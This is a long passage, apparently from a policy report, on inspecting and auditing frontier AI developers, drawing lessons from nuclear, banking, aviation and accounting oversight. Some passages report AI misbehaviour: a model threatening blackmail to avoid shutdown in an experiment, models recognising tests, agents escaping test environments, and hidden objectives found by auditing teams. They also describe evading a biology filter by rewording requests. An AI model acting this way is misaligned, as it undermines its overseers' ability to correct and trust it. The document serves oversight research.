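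These powers mostly concern models on the European market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may struggle to examine an accident during training. The Commission also requests information from outside the company, which works best when investigators already know what to ask for.

### Staff, pay and politics

Most critics of government inspection doubt that agencies can do it well. The American AI safety centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Its British counterpart receives about eight times as much. In April the American centre had a director for only a few days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of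 the centre's parent institute now runs both. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A government can't match the pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the British institute has still attracted top technical staff on lower salaries. But it is easier to find a few dozen people who want to do public service for a couple of years than to staff a permanent inspectorate for every frontier developer.

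The Trump administration does not want compulsory inspection. Its June order rules out using the voluntary framework to create mandatory licences or permits, and in September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". Congress could still require inspection by law, but Trump would choose the officials who carried it out.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more prominence and money. Government inspectors answer to political superiors even though they have no client to please. This weakens the case for relying on the state alone, and is one reason to let private evaluators publish their own findings alongside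 any official review.

Hatheway adds that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Inspectors in other industries have had strong legal powers for decades, and their record shows what those powers accomplish when the inspector works inside the company.

### Inspectors who live near the reactor

In its early years the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent inspectors to nuclear plants from regional offices. Between visits, they depended heavily on the operator's records. In 1977 the commission authorised a programme of resident inspectors, who would work at a plant every day.

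The programme had not reached Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, by 28 March 1979. That morning a valve stuck open in one of the plant's reactors, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that NRC inspectors frequently failed to make independent evaluations. Their manual was so long that many inspectors did not understand exactly what they were supposed to do. According to its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the NRC expanded the programme afterwards so that at least two inspectors live near each plant and work only there.

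A resident inspector usually starts the day in the control room, reading the overnight logs and talking to the operators on shift. The inspector attends the plant's planning meetings, watches tests and repairs, and walks through the buildings to check that safety equipment is ready for use. They also read the plant's list of reported faults to see whether managers are fixing them. After an accident, the NRC has somebody nearby who already knows the plant.

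Federal rules require the plant to give resident inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation precautions. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. An AI evaluator with a badge and a laptop would have much the same access, but the published terms of the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements include no ban on warnings. At an AI company, such a ban could stop managers from alerting a team when an evaluator opens its logs.

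Residents can stay at one plant for at most seven years and may not own shares in the companies they regulate. They report to an NRC regional office, which also sends specialists for work that two generalists couldn't do, such as detailed inspections of fire protection. These arrangements reduce the risk that an inspector comes to identify with the plant's staff.

Resident inspectors did not prevent a serious failure at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should have spotted the corrosion. Its inspectors had known about some of the signs but did not recognise how important they were or pass on everything they knew.

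The agency's managers were also at fault. The NRC had wanted plants like Davis-Besse inspected for related cracking by the end of 2001, but it let this one run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency allowed the delay largely to spare the operator financial loss. So even an inspector who understood the leak would have had to persuade superiors who were reluctant to close the plant.

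Another weakness, which the GAO found in 2013, was that the NRC's regions differed considerably in how many low-level violations they reported. The NRC had not fully worked out why. If competent inspectors disagree about a pump with detailed specifications, inspectors at two AI companies will probably disagree more.

Resident inspectors are still useful because they see ordinary problems that a visitor would miss and can check a manager's account against the plant itself. Davis-Besse shows that they also need the expertise to interpret what they see.

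### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who have faced the best-known accusations that resident supervisors become too lenient. At the largest American banks, examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work on site for much of the year. They read internal risk reports and board papers, meet managers, and examine particular activities, such as how the bank estimates possible trading losses. If they find a weakness, they can formally require the bank to correct it. They also rate the bank, but the rating and the examiners' letters are not public.

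After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed staff and reported in 2009 that they were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to challenge their superiors. They also sought consensus, which could weaken a worrying finding before it reached senior staff. One manager described seeing "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job. Capture is the tendency of regulators to adopt the interests of those they regulate.

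The New York Fed hired new examiners, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that conclusion and dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it had dismissed her over her performance.

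Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings in 2014. In them, supervisors privately express doubts about a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander, but raise those doubts only gently with Goldman. The recordings support Beim's account of deference, but are weaker evidence of why Segarra lost her job.

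The courts did not settle the dispute either. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014, partly because the whistleblower statute did not cover her complaint. She had accused Goldman of ignoring a Federal Reserve guidance letter, rather than a law or regulation. An inspector at an AI company could lack protection for the same reason, since most of the detailed expectations for AI companies come from voluntary frameworks.

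Rotating inspectors is the usual remedy for capture, but those who leave take knowledge of the firm with them. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that New York Fed examiners had identified risks in that office years earlier and proposed a closer look that never took place. A reorganisation in 2011 had broken up the supervisory team, and much of its knowledge of the office was lost. A period of overlap between the outgoing and incoming examiners would have helped preserve it.

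Examiners knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it collapsed in March 2023. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to a review led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. In August 2022, its supervisors had started work on a formal agreement to fix some of the weaknesses, but they had not delivered it when the bank failed seven months later. Barr's team also heard that a policy change had put pressure on supervisors to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting.

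The supervisors had legal power but used it too slowly for it to do much good. They also underestimated some of the dangers, including how badly rising interest rates would hurt the bank. After an examiner files a finding, someone more senior still has to decide when the bank has had long enough to fix the problem.

The economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi looked for more systematic evidence of leniency in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the economists could compare how each treated the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The gap was related to the weight that state supervisors gave to the local economy, and partly to their resources. The economists found no support for the idea that state examiners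 were lenient to win jobs at the banks.

Supervising from a distance also seems to carry risks. Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021) that after the Comptroller closed local field offices, the banks those offices had supervised took on more debt relative to their capital and were more likely to fail. Neither paper follows individual examiners to see whether they become more lenient after years at one bank, so the case for rotation rests more on testimony such as Beim's than on measurement. Together, the two papers suggest that the supervisor's institution and its priorities matter at least as much as physical closeness to the bank.

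### Boeing's employees as the regulator's delegates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees make certification decisions on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself. Under a system that Boeing had adopted by 2009, Boeing selected and managed them in a unit that the FAA oversaw as a whole. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit, and the FAA office that oversaw them had roughly 45 staff.

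Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing and did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become during development.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, a delay that could have been catastrophic in flight. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

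The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation authorities had already reported signs of such pressure in 2019. Boeing set these employees' pay and decided on their promotions, so reporting a problem could put them at odds with their managers.

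Government staff faced pressure too. The committee described cases where FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts after Boeing objected to their conclusions. Replacing Boeing's delegates with federal employees would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but made the FAA approve each new delegate individually and assign its own advisers to support them. Managers who interfere with a delegate's work risk civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS to the FAA, and their employees have stronger whistleblower protection. The FAA must also review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of certain critical design features.

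The changes helped only partly. An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against delegates, but that managers could still affect delegates' salaries and their chances of keeping their jobs in a layoff.

The closest equivalent in AI would be a law that let a developer's own safety team certify its models for the government. The team would know the models better than any outsider, just as Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft. However, the developer would pay the team's salaries, and many members would hold shares that could lose value if a release were late.

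### What would carry over to AI companies

Inspectors at AI companies should ultimately report to someone outside the company. Their own organisation should set their pay, promotion and assignments, and somebody who doesn't work alongside the developer's staff should review their judgements. METR's researchers at Anthropic already meet the first condition, because METR employs them. Segarra's case and Davis-Besse suggest that inspectors should also be able to record a dissent that their superiors can't delete.

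Rotation would also suit AI inspectors, though seven years is too long. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times a year, so an inspector could become friendly with the staff over a dozen generations of models. A term of two or three years, with a few months' overlap between inspectors, seems more suitable. The shortage of specialists makes even this hard, and developers may object to an inspector who knows their trade secrets moving to a competitor's offices. Nuclear operators have less reason to worry about this because they are not racing each other. A government or a large evaluator could instead rotate inspectors between a developer's offices and its own headquarters.

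A legal right of access would help when a developer refuses to sign an agreement or lets one lapse. Someone must also have the power to make the company act on a finding, and be willing to use it. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners could require corrections, but problems they knew about still grew.

The NRC's model fits AI less well in other respects. A nuclear plant changes slowly, and its operator has to document significant modifications. At an AI company, engineers can change the training code, the safeguards and the monitoring system in an afternoon, so a checklist from January may not cover the system in use by June. Inspectors also couldn't see most of the important equipment by walking round the office. They would need searchable records of every change, and probably software to read them. The speed of change is also an argument for resident inspectors, because an auditor who comes once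 a year would miss most of the changes.

A nuclear inspector also has settled rules to apply. Each plant's licence contains technical specifications, which state, for example, how long the plant may run with a safety pump out of service before the operator must shut the reactor down. The inspector can check whether the pump is working and, if not, how long it has been out of service. A resident at Larkspur who discovered that a monitor had been off for a week would find no comparable time limit in law, and would have to rely on a framework that Larkspur had written itself.

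## Whether there are standards firm enough to audit against

All four designs assume that auditors have standards to check against. Sceptics argue that nobody can yet reliably measure the most serious risks from AI, so an auditor who reports that a developer has those risks under control is presenting an opinion as a finding. If they are right, embedding auditors with developers or licensing them won't help much.

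### The case that auditing is premature

Ajeya Cotra, who works for the evaluator METR but writes in a personal capacity, makes one of the most detailed objections. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, Larkspur might announce that it closely monitors the AI agents its staff use. An auditor could confirm that a monitor exists, but it is hard to say what finding would disprove the announcement. If Larkspur instead claimed that its monitor had checked every agent session in June, a single unchecked session would disprove the claim.

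Cotra is most concerned about the loss of human control over AI. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape control. Companies publish their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on the tests. It is also hard to say how large the risk could be even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI that helps to build AI will suddenly produce much more capable systems. Cotra says that no company has published claims covering every important question about this risk. An auditor could therefore confirm everything a company says and still miss the main danger.

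Cotra thinks outsiders should spend less effort confirming claims and more producing evidence. Investigators would form hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy the practices that worked, and scientists who don't profit from faster AI could form their own views. Readers could also tell a thorough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR withheld the prompts and code behind its report on the Hugging Face attack, and developers redact evidence too.

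She disagrees with the supporters of auditing mainly about timing. She wants the whole industry to follow common technical standards on loss of control, but thinks companies and scientists must first agree on how large the risk is and how well current precautions work.

Researchers who design evaluations also worry that even a precise claim may go beyond what the test showed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues object in *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) that companies test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then make much broader claims. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that experts don't agree on what the key risks are or how they might arise.

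AI agents make this harder. Reuel told NPR that results vary more as researchers move from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then to testing several agents together. After a workshop in April 2026, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues concluded in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (2026) that many existing practices don't suit systems that act by themselves over time. Some models also recognise tests, and Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to study models that believe nobody is watching.

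Evaluators have also sometimes overstated their results. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests of "scheming", in which researchers look for signs that a model is secretly working against its users or developers. It found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* The institute compared them to 1970s research that credited apes with using sign language. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair if he shut it down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and repeatedly closed off the model's other options. They defend this as a way to learn what a model can do under pressure, which seems fair, but the result does not show how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

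The California Chamber of Commerce made a more practical objection to AB 1405. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of a state Senate hearing, reports that the Chamber's witness called the bill "premature". Like the Business Software Alliance, she said the field lacked standards, and she warned that a registry without them would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The concern is reasonable, although the Chamber represents businesses that would rather avoid new rules. If two registered auditors examined Larkspur and disagreed, readers would not know whether one had made a mistake or the two had used different criteria, and after a few such cases readers might ignore both auditors.

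### What an auditor could use as criteria

The most readily available criteria are in the developer's own framework. An auditor can easily check a promise to test before every release, but has to decide what a promise of "appropriate" safeguards means. Thresholds can also be vague. METR could not say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed one, and an auditor can't give a clear pass or fail if a specialist evaluator can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

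Statutes create duties that a developer can't rewrite. Some are exact, such as the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. But Illinois' law leaves developers to define acceptable risk in their own frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, and there is no accepted method for doing that.

A law can also set a clear test that is too narrow to be effective. New York City requires audits of AI hiring tools, in which the auditor compares how often a tool favours people of different sexes and races. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour. CDT sets out eight factors it considers necessary for effective assessment. It warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk,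 neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, make particular people responsible for it, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify omitting any. A certifier examines the company and can award a certificate, usually valid for three years with yearly follow-up visits.

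The standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, because each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. In principle, Larkspur could obtain a certificate and still release a model that helps people make pathogens, if it had assessed and accepted that risk under its own procedure. The certificate would be better evidence that someone at Larkspur is responsible for the biology filter and investigates when it fails.

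ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out what certifiers need to know about AI and how they should plan their audits, in addition to the general rules for certification bodies. Commenting on the White House Accord, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. ISO/IEC 42006 is a partial answer, since it gives accreditation bodies something to check certifiers against. But it concerns certifiers' competence to audit management systems, so a firm could meet it without being able to judge a biology test.

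Accountants also check statements that have nothing to do with financial accounts, under what they call attestation standards. The main international one is ISAE 3000. Suppose Larkspur's managers state that the filter covered all public use of the model from January to June. An accountant could examine the logs and report with one of two levels of confidence:

- For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give a direct opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects. This is a high level of confidence, though not certainty.
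- For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

Under ISAE 3000, an accountant should accept the work only if the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners using them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. The statement about Larkspur's filter could probably pass this test, but a statement that Larkspur's models are unlikely to escape human control would probably fail it today, since experts disagree about how to measure that risk. Accountancy's rules therefore support part of Cotra's case.

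They also offer a compromise for unsettled subjects. Under a separate standard for "agreed-upon procedures", an accountant performs specified checks and reports the results without drawing an overall conclusion. For example, Larkspur could ask for a count of the agent sessions that went unmonitored and leave readers to decide whether the number is worrying.

### How much confidence each audit justifies

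Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that extend the accountants' distinction. Each level requires more access, time and evidence than the one below it, and lets a reader conclude more.

| Level | Access | Time | Evidence | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Several versions of one model through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | The auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities, limited attempts to break the safeguards, some interviews | The auditor found no glaring problem in this system |
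| 2: Moderate | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; decision records, samples of logs and training data, staff in several departments | At least several months | Repeats of some of the developer's tests; checks that the tested model is the one in use, and that staff follow written policy | The developer did what it claimed in the areas sampled, unless it is deceiving the auditor |
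| 3: High | Full access to every model; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several years | Continuous monitoring of training, deployment and computing use; review of major decisions as they happen | The conclusion is very likely to be true of the whole company |
| 4: Very high | Full access for several independent teams, including to hardware and tamper-evident records | Continuous | Checks on the hardware, surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, attempts to defeat the auditors' own tools | The company is keeping to its limits, even if it has strong reasons to cheat |

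At Level 1, the auditor can miss a capability that takes skill to bring out. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not call Level 1 an audit. A Level 2 auditor can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but not a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud. Even at Level 3, an auditor could miss deception that involved tampering with the monitoring equipment. Brundage and colleagues think that Level 4 might eventually be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China.

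They estimate that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They call these estimates very uncertain. In January 2026, they expected Level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and Level 3 perhaps in early 2027 if large investments began soon.

Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI has much of the access of Level 2. But a Level 2 conclusion depends on the sample being representative, and OpenAI selects the models, checkpoints and staff that Apollo can examine. METR's permanent presence at Anthropic resembles Level 3, though METR doesn't have authority to examine everything. METR does meet one Level 3 condition, that the auditor's funding come from outside the company.

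An assurance level indicates how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusion, not how demanding the criteria were. A Level 4 audit could establish with near certainty that a company had followed a framework, even if that framework was lax. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing also needs meaningful safety standards.

More access does not necessarily produce better evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make evaluators' results useful now that leading companies have promised them access. An embedded evaluator may be able to open millions of records but still has to choose a question, decide which records would answer it, and work out what result would show that the company is wrong.

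### One biology safeguard under three kinds of audit

Suppose Larkspur claims that its filter blocks dangerous biology requests. Larkspur's framework requires the filter to stop at least 99 per cent of the requests on a test list before release. Larkspur tries 1,000 requests, and the filter stops 994.

A compliance auditor would check whether Larkspur ran the test before release, used the version customers received, counted every result, and kept the filter on afterwards. The auditor might repeat part of the test. Larkspur scored 99.4 per cent, so it passes.

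In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what the researchers in any AI evaluation measured and which claims the measurement supports. Larkspur measured how often its filter stops requests like those on its list, which doesn't show that the filter would stop a determined person. If someone rewords a request 200 times, and each version has an independent 0.6 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.994^200, or about 70 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learned from each refusal could do better.

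An adequacy assessor would notice this problem. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as judging for themselves whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, but here an outsider would judge this independently. Biologists and people skilled at defeating filters would try other languages, disguise their requests, and split one dangerous question into ten harmless-looking ones. They might recommend a harder test and a rule that suspends accounts after repeated refusals. Larkspur adopts both, and the assessor concludes that its framework is adequate.

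The risk could remain because the framework doesn't describe everything that happens at Larkspur. Perhaps the company turns the filter off for approved research laboratories, which need to ask about pathogens, and someone has posted one laboratory's password online. The assessor would miss the leak, having studied the filter assuming that every request from the public passes through it. The compliance auditor wouldn't find it either, because Larkspur's framework doesn't mention these exemptions.

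In an open-ended investigation, investigators would start by asking how somebody could get dangerous help from this model despite the filter. They would talk to engineers, list the possible routes, and search the records for conversations that should not have taken place. They might well discover the exemption, and then the leaked password. Larkspur would close the account, and after six weeks the investigators would report that they had found no other route.

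That report is reassuring only if the investigators looked in the right places. They may not have thought to ask about an old copy of the model on a contractor's server, without a filter. Larkspur may also accidentally weaken the filter in an update the following week. Because an investigation has no fixed list of checks, nobody can easily compare Larkspur's result with another company's, or tell whether a clean report means that the safeguards are good or that the investigators didn't think of the right things to check.

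The three kinds of work are more useful together, because an investigation of the kind Cotra favours can produce criteria for later audits. Once investigators have found the leaked password, an assessor can say that an adequate framework must include a monthly review of every exemption. A compliance auditor can then check each month that the review took place, at fairly low cost and without rediscovering the problem.

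### Standards that grew out of practice

Supporters of auditing reply that other industries began inspections before they had good standards. The boiler explosion that led to Germany's TÜV was preventable, according to Koivula and Tlaie, but regular inspections were not yet common. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began work in 1866, and inspectors spent almost half a century learning what made boilers fail before American engineers published their first national boiler code in 1915.

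Financial auditing also developed partly through its failures. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the assets of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had not counted the stock in its warehouses or asked its supposed customers whether they owed it money, because standard practice required neither. The profession made both checks standard the following year. Businesses today would not work without audited financial statements, as the Transparency Coalition's chief executive said at the California hearing, but accountants had been auditing companies for generations before they adopted some checks that now seem obvious.

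Something similar has started in AI. AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. SecureBio disclosed its conditions, as NPR reported, so readers could compare them with the standard and tell that the evaluation had been rushed.

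Writing a standard down also makes its faults easier to criticise. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that AEF-1 does not cover several conflicts of interest, including an evaluator's recent employment and pending job offers. The AI Evaluator Forum can now close these gaps or explain why it won't.

Government institutes are writing guidance too. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do, including multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but doesn't explain how to build them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), is part of the same international effort and recommends publishing enough for readers to understand and use the results responsibly. So far the guidance is mostly about how to run and report tests, and does much less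 to settle what score would make a model safe enough to release.

The historical comparison has limits. Boilers exploded often enough for inspectors to learn from the accidents, but those accidents killed many people, including 58 at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905. Nobody wants to learn about loss of control from similar disasters. A model may also behave differently because someone is testing it, unlike the boxes an accountant counts in a warehouse.

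But auditors can learn from smaller failures before a catastrophe. Agents have already broken out of test environments, and monitors have missed things they should have caught. Investigators have also reached useful conclusions about loss of control. Mallen is cautious about how far test results apply, but he told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that imperfect evaluations are far better than making policy without evidence.

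The sceptics seem right about some audits and wrong about others. An auditor can already check whether a filter was on, whether a test came before a release, and whether staff reviewed a monitor's alerts. Waiting for a science of loss of control would delay these checks needlessly. But it would be premature to certify that a developer's risk of losing control of its models is acceptably low. An honest report on that risk would describe the evidence and the disagreements rather than give a simple pass.

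### What would settle the dispute

More experience with audits will help only if someone measures how well they work. One way to do this is to plant a fault and see whether auditors find it. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams discovered the objective, and the fourth, which could study the model only from outside, did not. The result is encouraging for auditors with good access, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. An overseer could run similar exercises at companies, for instance by having a few managers secretly switch off a noncritical monitor for a day.

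Another way is to have two teams audit the same claim with the same access, without conferring until both have reported. This would directly test whether criteria are reliable in the accountants' sense. If competent teams usually agreed about biology filters but not about loss of control, lawmakers would know which audits to require first. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, a second Level 1 audit would be a small expense for a leading developer.

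Auditors could also publish predictions before each release, such as the chance that outsiders will defeat the filter within three months, and give their reasons. After a few dozen releases, readers could see whether the filters that auditors trusted had held up better than the ones they criticised. This would not show whether auditors can foresee a catastrophe, which may never happen or may happen only once. But if auditors could not predict even ordinary failures, the case for mandatory audits would be much weaker.

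## Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

In most industries, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it the next year. This can give even an auditor with good criteria a financial reason to leave a fault out of its report.

### What honesty can cost

The numbers in this example are invented. Larkspur hires an audit firm to check its statement that the biology filter was on from January to June, and the firm finds that the filter was off for most of March. If the firm reports this, Larkspur will replace it. The firm earns $200,000 a year in profit from Larkspur and expects to keep the work for five more years, so reporting the lapse would cost it $1 million.

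If the firm leaves March out, it has a 5 per cent chance of being found out and losing $8 million in lawsuits and departing clients. The expected cost of the lenient report is $400,000, so the firm is therefore $600,000 better off if it keeps quiet.

More generally, leniency pays when F is greater than p × C. F is the future profit that an honest report would cost the auditor, p is the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and C is what the exposure would cost. Each remedy changes one of these numbers or leaves them all alone:

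| Change | Cost of an honest report (F) | Expected cost of a lenient report (p × C) | Which pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $0.4 million | Lenient |
| The firm also expects $2 million in profit from consulting for Larkspur | $3 million | $0.4 million | Lenient |
| The law bans fees that depend on the result | $1 million | $0.4 million | Lenient |
| Another firm must take over after one more year | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | Honest |
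| Inspectors repeat a random sample of audits, which raises p to 25 per cent | $1 million | $2 million | Honest |
| A regulator assigns auditors, whatever they reported last time | $0 | $0.4 million | Honest |

The ban on result-dependent fees makes no difference here because the firm's profit comes from future contracts, which Larkspur can end without giving a reason. Consulting makes the problem much worse, because the chance of exposure would then have to be above 37.5 per cent to outweigh $3 million in lost profit.

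Assigning the audit firm removes its reward for leniency but doesn't give it a reason to work hard. Searching six months of logs costs money, and a firm on a fixed fee earns the same whether or not it notices the gap in March. Repeating some audits would help with this too.

Most auditors would not suppress a finding for money, but the same incentive can influence them in less obvious ways. For instance, if Larkspur's managers say that what happened in March was only a logging fault, the auditor may decide not to press them.

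### The experiment in Gujarat

The best direct evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Every year, factories there with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution and reported the readings to the state's environmental regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

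Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 for the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. The experiment ran for two years and changed several things at the selected plants:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, which was enough to pay for a proper audit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
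- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Some of them were auditing plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new incentives applied, so better auditors alone can't explain the improvement.

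The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. This makes sense because the regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, but mostly reserved such penalties for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to lose from an honest reading.

We can't tell from the experiment which change mattered most. Every plant with a randomly assigned auditor also had central payment and possible back-checks, so the researchers could not, for example, compare random assignment alone with back-checks alone. Accuracy pay began a year later, which allows a before-and-after comparison, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that somebody might check their work. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its official scheme in 2015, although the researchers had tested it only in combination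 with the other changes.

Credit ratings isolate the effect of who pays somewhat better. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged the companies, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's made the same switch, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This suggests that being paid by the company under assessment is enough to make an assessor more generous, although it wasn't a randomised experiment.

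Pollution is easier to check than much of what matters in AI. An engineer can put a second probe in a chimney and compare its reading with the first. A second auditor could search Larkspur's logs for hours when the filter was off, so the Gujarat reforms should transfer well to compliance audits. They would be harder to apply to a judgement that the risk of losing control of a model is low, because if two assessors disagreed, a regulator would not know whose pay to cut.

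### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its accounts. It admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated several years of profits, and filed for bankruptcy the next month. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work.

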